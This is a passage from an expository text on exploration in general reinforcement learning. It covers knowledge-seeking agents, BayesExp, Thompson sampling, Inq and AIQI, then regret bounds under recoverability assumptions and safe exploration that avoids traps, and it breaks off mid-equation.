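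Suppose the agent is in front of the door and has two candidthe candidates: the door leads nowhere, with a weight of 90%, or there is a reward behind it, with a weight of 10%. The mixture gives "nothing" a probability of 0.9, so the first candidate's divergence is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15, and the second's is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, which is 0.47 bits. This equals the agent's whole entropy, because looking behind the door once shows which candidate is correct. If both candidates had predicted the same result, both divergences would have been zero. An action is informative only to the extent that the candidates' predictions of its result differ.

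### Agents that seek only knowledge

An agent can also treat knowledge as its only goal. Laurent Orseau introduced such agents in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* to model an agent that needs no teacher to define its rewards. Aslanides and colleagues describe three versions, which differ from a reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in their utility function. The square and Shannon agents value percepts to which the mixture assigned low probability, while the Kullback–Leibler agent values information gain.

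Suppose that, instead of trying the door, the agent can look at a screen that shows one of four patterns, each with probability ¼ in every candidate environment. If the agent plans only one step ahead, the expected utilities are as follows.

| Agent | Utility of percept e | Door | Screen | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | −0.82 | −0.25 | Screen |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(e) | 0.47 | 2 | Screen |
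| Kullback–Leibler | Information gain | 0.47 | 0 | Door |

A percept can be improbable because the agent does not know which candidate is true, or because every candidate predicts a random outcome. The first two agents cannot distinguish these cases. The screen is unpredictable only because it is random, so the agent learns nothing from it. But the Shannon agent is rewarded with 2 bits for watching it at every step, forever, and with only 0.47 bits, once, for the door. The Kullback–Leibler agent counts only uncertainty about which candidate is true, so it ignores the screen.

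Deterministic environments have no noise, so the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents have the same objective in them. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. This does not conflict with the result of Lattimore and Hutter, who measured optimality by reward, because an agent that seeks only information never has to give up exploring to collect a reward.

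Even without noise, the Shannon agent can still choose an uninformative action if the environment may end. Leike gives an example with two candidate environments and two actions. After action α, the environment continues with probability 0.1 and returns a percept that identifies the true candidate. After action β, it continues with probability 0.5 and returns the same percept whichever candidate is true. The Shannon agent values α at 0.43 and β at 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing about which candidate is true.

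*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that the Kullback–Leibler agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because a trap where nothing new ever happens is of little use to a knowledge-seeking agent. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI does not do in general. But it does not seek reward, so an agent that has to earn reward can explore this way only part of the time.

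### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore developed in his 2013 thesis, alternates between the Kullback–Leibler agent and the ordinary Bayes-optimal agent. It has a threshold ε that falls towards zero over time, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the highest information gain that any policy could be expected to produce within one effective horizon.
2. If this is above the current threshold, follow that policy for the whole horizon.
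3. Otherwise, take one step of the Bayes-optimal policy for reward.

The agent cannot keep exploring at the same rate forever, because it has only a finite amount to learn. In the maze with 100 equally likely cells, the total is 6.64 bits. While the threshold is at least 0.1, each burst gains more than 0.1 bits in expectation, so the expected number of such bursts, averaged over all the agent's candidates, is at most 66. The true environment has a weight of 1/100 in this average, so the expected number there could be up to 100 times higher, about 6,600, which is still finite.

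When BayesExp is not exploring, no policy is expected to give it more than ε bits of information within the horizon. The candidate environments that still have significant posterior weight therefore nearly agree about the result of every plan of that length, including plans the agent has never tried. In Orseau's proof, AIXI lacks this agreement about untried plans. Because BayesExp's predictions are nearly correct for all plans, the Bayes-optimal plan is nearly optimal in the true environment. The threshold ε has to keep falling, because otherwise the agent would never resolve its small remaining uncertainties.

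BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, a single burst of exploration could take up a fixed share of the agent's life. BayesExp cannot achieve strong asymptotic optimality, because it may keep starting new bursts forever, each lasting a whole horizon.

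The argument also needs a prior with finite entropy, but a prior over infinitely many environments may have infinite entropy. For a related agent, Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making an environment's prior weight fall slightly faster with the length of its program than it does in AIXI.

An agent that has nothing left to learn may still not know which environment it is in. *AIXIjs* mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before Tuesday can refute. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent's predictions over the effective horizon to become accurate often enough, but it does not require the agent to settle such questions in advance.

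### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for choosing between uncertain options. The version for general environments, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, describe it, has three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's current beliefs.
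2. Act optimally for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the beliefs and draw again.

The agent explores without calculating information gain. It sometimes draws an environment in which an unfamiliar action is best, then acts for one horizon as if that environment were the true one.

Thompson sampling differs from AIXI in the previous section's example of two buttons, a safe one that always gives ½ and one that may start to give 1 at an unknown step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent that tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing never tries it again. A Thompson sampling agent in the same position assigns a probability of 1/103 to the button ever giving 1. If it uses the 1% horizon, it draws a new environment every 44 steps. Once enough time has passed, in about one draw in a hundred the button already gives 1, so the agent tries it. If the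 button started to give 1 at step 500, the agent will usually find out within about 5,000 steps.

Leike and colleagues proved that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, and neither do the weights of its most serious rivals, so the agent keeps drawing each of them. It therefore keeps testing the policy that is optimal for each one, and any rival that makes wrong predictions about these policies loses its weight. Eventually the agent almost always draws an environment ρ that agrees with the true environment μ, to within some small error, about the value of both their optimal policies. Then, ignoring small errors,

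value of μ's best policy in μ ≈ its value in ρ ≤ value of ρ's best policy in ρ ≈ its value in μ.

So the agent's policy is nearly as good as the best policy in the true environment. Unlike the result for BayesExp, this result does not require the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

The agent is not strongly optimal. If the second button never gives reward, the agent still occasionally draws an environment in which it does, though less and less often. It then presses that button for 44 steps, because it does not draw again until the horizon ends. Its shortfall at the start of such a run is 0.495. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent is not strongly optimal with an environment in which it wastes only one extra step each time, but this too happens infinitely often. They expect that drawing a new environment at every step could give strong optimality under strict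 conditions on the discount.

Leike and colleagues proved only that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This does not imply weak asymptotic optimality, which they explicitly left as an open question. Several later papers, including those by Aslanides and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues, nevertheless list Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal.

Thompson sampling also explores less thoroughly than BayesExp. It tries only actions that are optimal in some environment it believes possible, so it ignores anything that could not lead to reward. BayesExp would investigate a complicated but worthless mechanism just because it did not know how the mechanism worked. But Thompson sampling can still explore far more than its beliefs justify. In the earlier example with 101 buttons, it presses about 50 useless ones to improve its reward from 0.999 to 1.

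Leike and colleagues point out that a designer can reduce this loss. The designer can include the Bayes mixture among the candidates with a weight of, say, 99%, and divide the remaining 1% among the other candidates in their original proportions. The mixture's weight then never changes, so the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its periods and tests single environments in the rest. It remains asymptotically optimal in mean and, judged by its own prior, loses little compared with AIXI. The occasional tests still prevent it from permanently giving up on an action.

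### Inq

In 2016 it was still unknown whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues presented one that is, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq). Like BayesExp, Inq looks for the most informative plans, but it never commits to carrying one out.

Cohen and colleagues call such a plan an expedition. At every step, Inq considers the most informative expedition of each length m, including those that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of

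1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × the expedition's expected information gain,

where η is a constant. If it chooses none of them, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term limits the probability to ½ for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for each two-step one and 1/36 for each three-step one, so that all the probabilities together never exceed 1. The second makes Inq explore less as it has less to learn.

This solves the problem of the rare door. Until Inq looks behind it, the expected gain stays at 0.47 bits, whether the door opens at step 4 or step 1,048,576. With η at 1, Inq tries the door with probability about 0.47 each time it opens, so it is practically certain to go through after a few openings.

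Inq's exploration must nevertheless die out, for the same reason as BayesExp's. Inq starts a one-step expedition with a probability of at most η times the expected gain, and it obtains the gain only when it explores. Summed over all steps, the square of this probability is therefore at most η × entropy / w, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. In the maze with 100 cells and η at 1, this bound is 6.64 × 100, or 664. The probability of a one-step expedition is therefore 0.1 or higher on at most 66,400 steps on average. For longer expeditions, of m steps, the argument uses a higher power of the probability, because Inq has to choose the same expedition m times in a row to complete it.

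If Inq's chance of following even the most informative expedition of a given length tends to zero, so does the information in every plan of that length. Inq's predictions for all such plans then become accurate, and it can choose the best one. Because it decides again at every step, it is never locked into an expedition that lowers its value, the way a Thompson sampling agent is when it presses a dead button for 44 steps.

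The drawback of this freedom is that Inq chooses each action of a ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/1,100, even if the expedition is highly informative. The chance that it makes ten such choices in a row is less than 1 in 10³⁰. It may reach the same place by other means, for instance because the Bayes-optimal policy leads there, but the proof does not rely on this.

The theorem also requires a bounded horizon. If the horizon kept growing, Inq might have to predict ever further ahead before it had learned to do so. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is not computable, and they note that no computable policy, random or not, could have the same guarantee. But a computer can run Inq if the list of candidate environments is finite.

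### AIQI

All of these agents reason about which environment they are in. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free: the agent learns directly how much reward tends to follow an action, without predicting what else will happen. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments. The agent is called AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction, where Q is the standard symbol for the value of an action.

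AIQI keeps a mixture of predictors, each of which maps a history and an action to probabilities for the total discounted reward over the next H steps. Without planning, the agent estimates this total for every action at each step and takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it acts at random with a fixed probability τ.

The agent learns the true total only H steps later, so its history always lacks the most recent results. AIQI therefore adds a result to its record only once every N steps, where N is at least H, and uses N interleaved predictors so that one is ready at each step.

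Kim and Lee proved that, with probability 1, the agent's shortfall eventually stays at or below any chosen tolerance ε if its settings are fine enough. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, their conditions hold when τ is 0.0001, H is 917 steps, N is 1,307 and rewards are rounded to 10,000 levels. Such an agent takes a random action about once every 10,000 steps for its entire life.

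This constant rate serves the same purpose as information gain in Inq. Every finite sequence of actions keeps a fixed chance of occurring, however old the agent is, so the agent's estimates also become accurate for actions it does not prefer. This holds even for a door that opens ever more rarely, because the agent has the same chance of trying it at every opening. But because the agent never stops acting at random, its shortfall need not tend to zero, and a smaller tolerance requires a smaller τ and hence even slower learning. The randomness is essential because no deterministic policy can guarantee a tolerance below ¼.

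The theorem also requires the agent's predictors to include the correct one. This condition is circular, because what follows an action depends on what the agent does next, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device. They also show that the same constant exploration makes Self-AIXI nearly optimal. Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023, learns a model of both its own behaviour and the environment. The original proof of its optimality relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified.

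Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not guaranteed to be self-optimising. By Hutter's theorem, AIXI can take over from another agent that has explored enough and act almost optimally. AIQI may fail to do so because it learns how much reward followed each action under the previous agent's behaviour. Suppose the previous agent often entered a room with two buttons, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, and nearly always pressed the one giving 0. AIXI would learn how both buttons work and plan to enter the room and press the right one. AIQI would learn that entering the room usually leads to little reward, and could stay outside. When AIQI acts from the start, its estimates improve along with its behaviour.

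### No deadline and no protection

None of these guarantees gives a time by which the agent will be nearly optimal, and no single deadline can hold for the class of all computable environments. For any proposed deadline, there is a version of the two-button problem in which the second button starts to give reward only afterwards. The agent cannot know when this will happen, and it cannot press the button constantly to find out. Leike and colleagues also think concrete convergence rates are unlikely for such large classes.

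For more limited classes of environments, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one and bounds the sample complexity, roughly the number of steps on which an agent is still far from optimal. It also proves lower bounds and shows that the algorithm adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case. But for agents that can learn every computable environment, the numbers from the proofs, such as 10¹⁹⁹ steps before an exploration burst is long enough, are not useful as forecasts.

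The guarantees do not include survival either. Suppose an agent has a dispenser worth 0.3 and believes that a nearby cell has a 99% chance of being a trap and a 1% chance of giving a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI stays away because the cell's expected value is only about 0.01. A Thompson sampling agent draws the favourable environment in one period out of a hundred on average, and then it enters the cell. Nothing it sees before entering changes its beliefs about the cell, so the probability that it has entered is 63% after 100 periods and over 99% after 500.

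BayesExp explores when the expected information exceeds a threshold, and Inq turns the expected information into a probability of exploring. Neither calculation includes the reward that might be lost. The Kullback–Leibler agent's aversion to traps helps only while there is more to learn elsewhere. Once the cell, which offers 0.08 bits, is the only thing left to examine, being trapped there does not reduce what the agent can learn, and BayesExp will enter when its threshold has fallen below 0.08. AIQI takes random actions at the same rate however dangerous they are.

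Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that strong asymptotic optimality is "not a guarantee of efficacy". They later proved that an agent that explores enough will be destroyed or incapacitated in environments that meet their assumptions. To show that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

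## Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Every agent fails on the two-action problem because a single wrong choice loses reward forever. The third answer to the exploration problem is to assume that the environment contains no such choice. If the effects of every mistake wear off, the agent can try everything, learn from the results and still lose only a vanishing share of the reward it would have collected by following the best policy from the start. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, argue that a learning agent needs such an environment. The agent does not know at first which actions are wrong, so it must be able to recover from the wrong ones it takes.

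Almost every proof of sublinear regret assumes in some form that every mistake can be undone. In the strongest version, something outside the agent returns it to its starting point. The weakest version requires only that past mistakes matter less over time.

### Resets between episodes

An episodic problem is divided into episodes of H steps, and the agent returns to the same starting point after each one. Suppose the two-action problem restarts every 100 steps. An agent that chooses wrongly in the first episode loses 100, but it then knows which environment it is in and chooses correctly in every later episode, so its regret never exceeds 100.

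Current theory still relies heavily on resets. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) analyses episodes that each start in a fresh sandbox from the same state, so it can compare the learner with what another policy would have achieved from that state. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, showed that when an adversary chooses the losses in an episodic problem, the best possible regret after T episodes is H√(SAT) up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per episode. The formula has no term for how hard it is to recover from a bad state, because the agent is reset after every episode.

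Resets limit the loss even when a mistake is fatal within an episode. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study an agent that does not know which actions are valid. An invalid action sends it to a "cemetery" state, where it receives nothing until the episode ends. They point out that a problem with such a state has to be episodic. If the agent knows everything else about the environment, it can treat each untested action as valid until the evidence rules this out. Its total regret is then at most the episode length, H, times the number of independent features that determine validity. With 20 features and episodes of 100 steps, the agent may die 20 times, but its total regret is at most 2,000.

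### Environments with a way back

Without resets, the agent has to return by its own actions or by luck. Researchers usually study this case in Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The grids in this section are such processes, so the agent can see which cell it is in.

The strictest condition is that the process is ergodic, but the word has two meanings. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses it for processes in which every policy eventually reaches every state. A grid is ergodic in this sense if a gust of wind replaces one move in ten with a random one, because even an agent that always tries to walk left will eventually reach the right-hand wall. Without wind, the grid fails this condition, because an agent that stands still visits only one cell. Hutter's definition, which the self-optimising theorem uses, requires only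 that some policy visits every state infinitely often, and the windless grid meets it.

A process is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. A mistake may waste time, but the agent can still reach every state afterwards. For finite processes, being communicating amounts to Hutter's version of ergodicity. The windless grid is communicating, and so is any maze in which the agent can walk every corridor in both directions.

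A weakly communicating process may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. For example, if the agent enters the maze down a slide that it cannot climb, it can never return to the top, but this does no lasting harm. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes the structure as a single class of recurrent states, which the agent can keep revisiting, and a set of transient states, which it passes through. The best long-run average reward is the same from every state, and the regret proofs depend on this property.

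### Diameter, bias span and the cost of learning

An agent that explores will have to make its way back many times, so Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter of a process to measure how long the way back can be. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages. On an open 10 by 10 grid without wind, the longest trip is between opposite corners, 9 steps across and 9 steps up, so D is 18.

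Later work often replaces the diameter with the bias span, the largest gap in total reward between two starting states when the agent behaves optimally from both. Suppose a dispenser in one corner gives an average reward of 0.8 per step. An agent that starts in the opposite corner reaches it after 18 steps and so collects 14.4 less than one that starts on the dispenser, which makes the bias span 14.4. If the dispenser is near the centre, no cell is more than 10 steps away and the span is 8, although the diameter is still 18. Adding a slide at the entrance makes the diameter infinite, because no policy leads back to the top, but increases the span by only a few steps' reward.

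Jaksch and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better than a certain regret on all processes of a given size and diameter. For any algorithm, some process with S states, A actions and diameter D makes its expected regret after T steps at least a constant times

√(DSAT).

A comparison with slot machines roughly explains this. An agent that chooses among B machines cannot avoid a regret of order √(BT) after T pulls, because it needs many pulls to tell a slightly better machine from the rest. The grid has S × A combinations of cell and action to test. If each test takes a trip of D steps, the agent has time for T/D tests, and each can add up to D to the regret. The regret is then about D × √(SA × T/D), which equals √(DSAT).

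For the grid, S is 100 and A is 5, since the agent can move in four directions or stand still. After a million steps this gives

√(18 × 100 × 5 × 1,000,000) ≈ 95,000,

or about 0.095 per step. After 100 million steps the total is ten times as large and the average is below 0.01. These figures only indicate the scale. The theorem has a constant of 0.015 in front of the root and applies to processes with at least ten actions. It also concerns the hardest process of a given size, and an empty grid is much easier than that.

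Jaksch and colleagues also gave an algorithm, UCRL2, whose regret is at most 34 × DS√(AT log(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. UCRL2 keeps a set of all processes that are plausible given its data, picks the one that allows the highest average reward, and acts as if it were real. It picks again whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. This guarantee covers the grid, but it is weak. With δ at 0.05, it ensures an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after about 10¹⁴ steps.

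### One trap cell

If one cell of the grid is a trap, no policy leads from it to any other cell, so the longest travel time, and with it the diameter, is infinite. The upper bound is then infinite too. It still holds but is uninformative, since rewards between 0 and 1 already limit the agent's loss over T steps to at most T.

The algorithm itself fails here, not just the proof. UCRL2 treats any untested action as a possible source of the maximum reward, so it enters the unvisited cell. This optimism makes it efficient on an open grid, but here, if the best dispenser yields 0.8, it leads to a regret of close to 800,000 after a million steps, compared with 95,000 in the previous calculation.

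Weak communication rules out only traps that the agent could have avoided. If the wind eventually blows the agent into the trap under every policy, the trap is the single recurrent class and all other cells are transient. Weak communication still holds, and the best long-run average reward is zero from every cell. Regret also stays low, because even the best policy ends up in the trap and can delay this only for a limited time on average.

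A finite diameter also helps little if the way back is very long. √(DSAT) falls below T only when T exceeds D × S × A, which is 9,000 steps for the open grid. If the trap has an exit that takes a million steps to reach, the threshold is 500 million steps.

### Recoverability

General environments need not have states that the agent can recognise or return to. Leike and colleagues therefore defined a condition that refers only to value. Take two agents in the same environment μ. One follows the optimal policy from the beginning. The other follows any policy π for t − 1 steps, however bad, and then switches to the optimal policy with full knowledge of μ. The environment is recoverable if, even for the worst π, the difference between their expected values at step t tends to zero:

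sup over π of | E[V\*(μ, h) if the optimal policy produced h] − E[V\*(μ, h) if π produced h] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here h is the history up to step t. The second agent only needs a future nearly as good as that of the agent that made no mistakes. It does not have to recover what it has lost or return to any particular place.

Leike and colleagues use this condition to connect the two standards of success. Their theorem says that a policy has sublinear regret in an environment if

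1. the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there,
2. the environment is recoverable, and
3. the discount gives every step a positive weight, never increases, and has an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

Asymptotic optimality takes the agent's present position as given, and recoverability ensures that this position is almost as good as the one the best policy would have reached. Together they imply that, from some step t₀ onwards, any rival's discounted lead over the agent stays below a small number ε. The last part of the proof turns this into a statement about undiscounted reward: the rival's total lead after m steps is at most

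t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × H,

where H is the effective horizon for ε at step m. With t₀ = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, H is 459 and the total lead after a million steps is at most about 11,500, or 0.0115 per step. As ε can be as small as one likes, the average loss tends to zero.

The conditions on the discount prevent the agent from ignoring any time steps. If some steps had no weight, the agent could lose any amount of reward at those steps without reducing its discounted return. The limit on the horizon is the same as for BayesExp and has the same purpose. Thompson sampling satisfies the first condition in every environment of its class, so it has sublinear regret in the recoverable ones.

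### The trouble with geometric discounting

Geometric discounting meets the third condition but makes the second very hard to meet. Suppose the dispenser is in one corner of the open grid, and π walks to the opposite corner and waits there. The agent needs 18 steps to get back. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value in the far corner is 0.99¹⁸ × 0.8, or 0.668, which is 0.132 below the value on the dispenser. This gap is the same at step 100 and at step one million. Because it does not tend to zero, even an empty grid is not recoverable under geometric discounting. To satisfy the definition, an environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster over time.

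A growing horizon removes the problem. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. The 1% horizon then grows without limit, but more slowly than the agent's age. It is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 steps at step one million. The loss from the same 18-step walk falls from 0.46 at step 100 to 0.07 at step 10,000 and 0.007 at step one million. Leike and colleagues note that with any growing horizon, every weakly communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent sees the states only partially.

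Where recoverability fails, even a fully informed agent can have linear regret without facing a trap like the one in the first section's example. Suppose the agent starts on a dispenser worth 0.3 in one corner of the grid, and a dispenser worth 0.8 is in the opposite corner. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth only 0.9¹⁸ × 0.8, or 0.12. The optimal discounted policy is to stay, which loses about 0.5 per step forever compared with going to the better dispenser. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the same agent would set out before step 100. So the theorem needs recoverability partly to exclude traps and partly to ensure that the agent is patient enough that pursuing its discounted goal avoids linear regret.

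### Catching up fast enough

Ryabko and Hutter avoid discounting by judging an agent on its long-run average reward. Their definition of "recoverable", which predates that of Leike and colleagues, requires that the best long-run average remain attainable after any finite sequence of actions. For any countable class of such environments, they construct a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best infinitely often, but the condition is too weak to prevent the average from dropping in between.

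To keep the average high, the agent must also be able to recover quickly. Ryabko and Hutter imagine a person A who takes k possibly bad actions and then learns the true environment, and a person B who has acted optimally all along. The environment is value-stable if, from then on, A falls behind B by only a further o(k), which becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. For example, A may lose a further √k, which is 100 after 10,000 such actions and 1,000 after a million. For any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy reaches the best average in all of them.

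They illustrate the difference with an endless ladder that has a slot machine on every rung. Suppose the machine at the bottom always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and the agent climbs 1,000 rungs before it learns this. If the action "down" takes it straight to the bottom, it loses one more reward and the environment is value-stable. If "down" moves it only one rung, it loses another 1,000, as many as it lost on the way up. The best average is still attainable, so the ladder is recoverable in their sense, but exploring it can lose much more reward. If an agent climbs for as many steps as it has lived so far and then comes back down one rung at a time, it triples its age without earning any more reward, so its average is at most a third when it gets back.

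Ryabko and Hutter prove that the o(k) requirement cannot be relaxed to k. They use a family of environments in which one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, except that in some of them the second action starts to give 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken the first. The agent faces the same dilemma as the very patient agents in the previous section, because it loses too much reward if it keeps testing the second action and may miss the higher reward if it stops.

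Value-stability holds in more environments than the conditions on Markov decision processes do. Every finite process that is ergodic in Hutter's sense is value-stable, and so is the task of predicting a sequence that the agent's actions cannot influence. The agent must be able to return to an earlier level of reward, but not to an earlier state. For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter prove a weaker guarantee. Under a similar condition on the speed of recovery, some policy achieves at least the average reward that is still attainable after the worst possible sequence of actions, which is zero in a maze with a trap cell.

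### What the theory of 2026 still assumes

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, present an algorithm for learning without resets whose regret grows at the best possible rate, √(bias span × SAT), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best earlier computationally efficient algorithm would need about 10¹⁰⁵ steps to reach this rate on the grid with the dispenser in the corner. The new one needs about a billion, or 72 million if it knows the bias span beforehand. If actions have no random effects, its regret hardly grows with time.

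All these results for average reward assume that the process is weakly communicating. The algorithm is also optimistic, like UCRL2, because it begins by valuing every action as if it led to a reward of 1 for ever. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes weak communication as one of the most general settings with positive results, and gives a simple example in which, without such an assumption, no learning policy succeeds in every candidate environment. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also makes this assumption, for agents that must respect constraints as well as earn reward.

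Zamir and colleagues also use a measure of regret that works without it. This measure, γ-regret, compares the reward at each step with the optimal value of the state in which the agent actually finds itself:

γ-regret = the sum over all steps t of V\*(sₜ) − rₜ,

where sₜ is the agent's state at step t, rₜ is its reward, and V\* is the optimal discounted value on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The best possible growth rate is √(SAT/(1 − γ)). The factor 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the diameter, so the bound stays finite whatever the environment contains. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 224,000 for the grid after a million steps, with or without a trap cell.

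The bound still holds because γ-regret is measured along the agent's own path, as in the second standard of success. In the two-action problem, the agent that chooses hell has a γ-regret of 1 after its first step and still has a γ-regret of 1 after a million, because nothing better is attainable in hell. Plaut and colleagues object to this measure for that reason and regard it as a less obvious form of the assumption that mistakes don't matter. Jaksch and colleagues had an objection that does not involve traps. If γ is 0, any agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret along its own path, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

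Zamir and colleagues prove an inequality that shows exactly what lies between the two measures. In a weakly communicating process,

regret ≤ γ-regret + T × the largest difference in V\* between any two states.

On the open grid with a discount factor of 0.99, the largest difference is 0.132, so the last term is 132,000 after a million steps. For a more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.999999, the term shrinks to 14.4, the bias span. The starting point then hardly matters, and low γ-regret implies low regret. If the grid has a trap cell, the difference between the trap and the best dispenser is 0.8 for every discount factor. The last term is then 800,000 however patient the agent is, and an agent that falls in early does lose that much.

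### Where the assumption is reasonable

In some settings, mistakes can be undone. A simulator can restart after any failure, and a game program can load its last saved position. In the building design problems that motivate Reboul and colleagues, an invalid design wastes only the time it takes to simulate it. In *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way*, Ambainis, Doriguello and Lim (2025) let their agent occasionally consult a simulator, without penalty, to ask what would follow any action in any state. The agent can then compute a good policy directly, without optimism about untested actions, and this gives better regret bounds than earlier work. For problems without episodes or discounting, they still require weak communication, which they call a mild assumption.

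Repair has a similar effect on physical systems. If someone picks up a fallen robot within an hour and the robot takes one step per second, the fall delays it by at most 3,600 steps and the diameter stays finite. For a task as large as the grid, √(DSAT) would then be about 13% of T after 100 million steps, or a little over three years. Learning would be slow but not hopeless, and the robot would learn something from each further fall.

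However, repairing an agent does not necessarily repair what it has damaged. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. If the owner replaces the car, it returns to its old state and prospects in the mathematics, but only because the model leaves out the passengers. Whether an environment counts as recoverable therefore depends on what its designer includes in the state and the reward.

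Plaut and colleagues also consider the reply that developers could train agents entirely in laboratories where every error is recoverable. They answer that a sufficiently general agent will meet real-world situations that were not in its training, and that models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The laboratory makes mistakes recoverable only in the situations it reproduces. An agent may learn there that trying unknown actions is worthwhile, which may be false outside. Ambainis and colleagues avoid this problem because their simulator follows the environment's true probabilities, but a real simulator does so only where its builders already know what would happen.

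The assumption is therefore strongest where someone has checked it, and least useful to an agent that must find out for itself whether its mistakes can be undone. Observing many harmless mistakes doesn't settle the question, because one untested cell can make the diameter infinite. An agent can instead make returning part of its task. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (Marin Moreno, 2026) replaces resets with policies that must bring a group of agents back to their initial distribution over states after a fixed number of steps. Under conditions that ensure suitable policies exist, its algorithms achieve sublinear regret, counting both losses and failure to return.

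## Exploring only where a way back is known

The fourth answer to the exploration problem is to keep the agent out of places it might not be able to leave, since the environment may contain traps. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiers, who avoid a slope that ends in a valley without a lift. Such an agent doesn't have to assume that it can undo every mistake, but it needs some knowledge or data from the start to judge whether a step has a way back before taking it.

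### A limit on the risk of not getting back

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent has a home state and assigns probabilities to the different ways its moves might work. Its designer sets a safety level δ. A plan is δ-safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time, could still get home with probability at least δ. This probability covers both the agent's uncertainty about the environment and chance events within it. The agent looks for the δ-safe plan with the largest exploration bonus, which can be given for revealing unseen cells, for example.

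In the first section's maze, a value-maximising agent accepted up to a 30% risk of being trapped in order to look for a better dispenser. With δ at 0.98, Moldovan and Abbeel's agent turns back once the risk exceeds about 2%, however good the dispenser might be.

The agent needs a single return plan that works across its whole belief. Suppose it considers two maps equally likely. In one, the left exit leads home and the right exit is a trap, and in the other the exits are reversed. Both maps contain a way home, but the agent does not know which exit to take, so its chance of getting home is ½. Averaging the maps would also be a mistake. If a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability, the average map has a door that opens half the time. In that map, an agent that kept trying the door would be certain to get through eventually, but the true probability is ½.

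Moldovan and Abbeel proved that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. In their proof, the way home leads through a series of barriers with three gates each. Whether a gate opens depends on an unknown yes-or-no fact, and the same fact can control gates in several barriers. The agent can get home only if some combination of facts opens at least one gate in every barrier. Deciding whether such a combination exists is 3SAT, a famously hard problem in logic.

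Their approximation uses the average map but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move either always works or never does, and the agent believes with probability p that it works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). For a door home with p at 0.95, the penalty is 0.095 per attempt, and the estimated chance v of getting home satisfies

v = −0.095 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × v,

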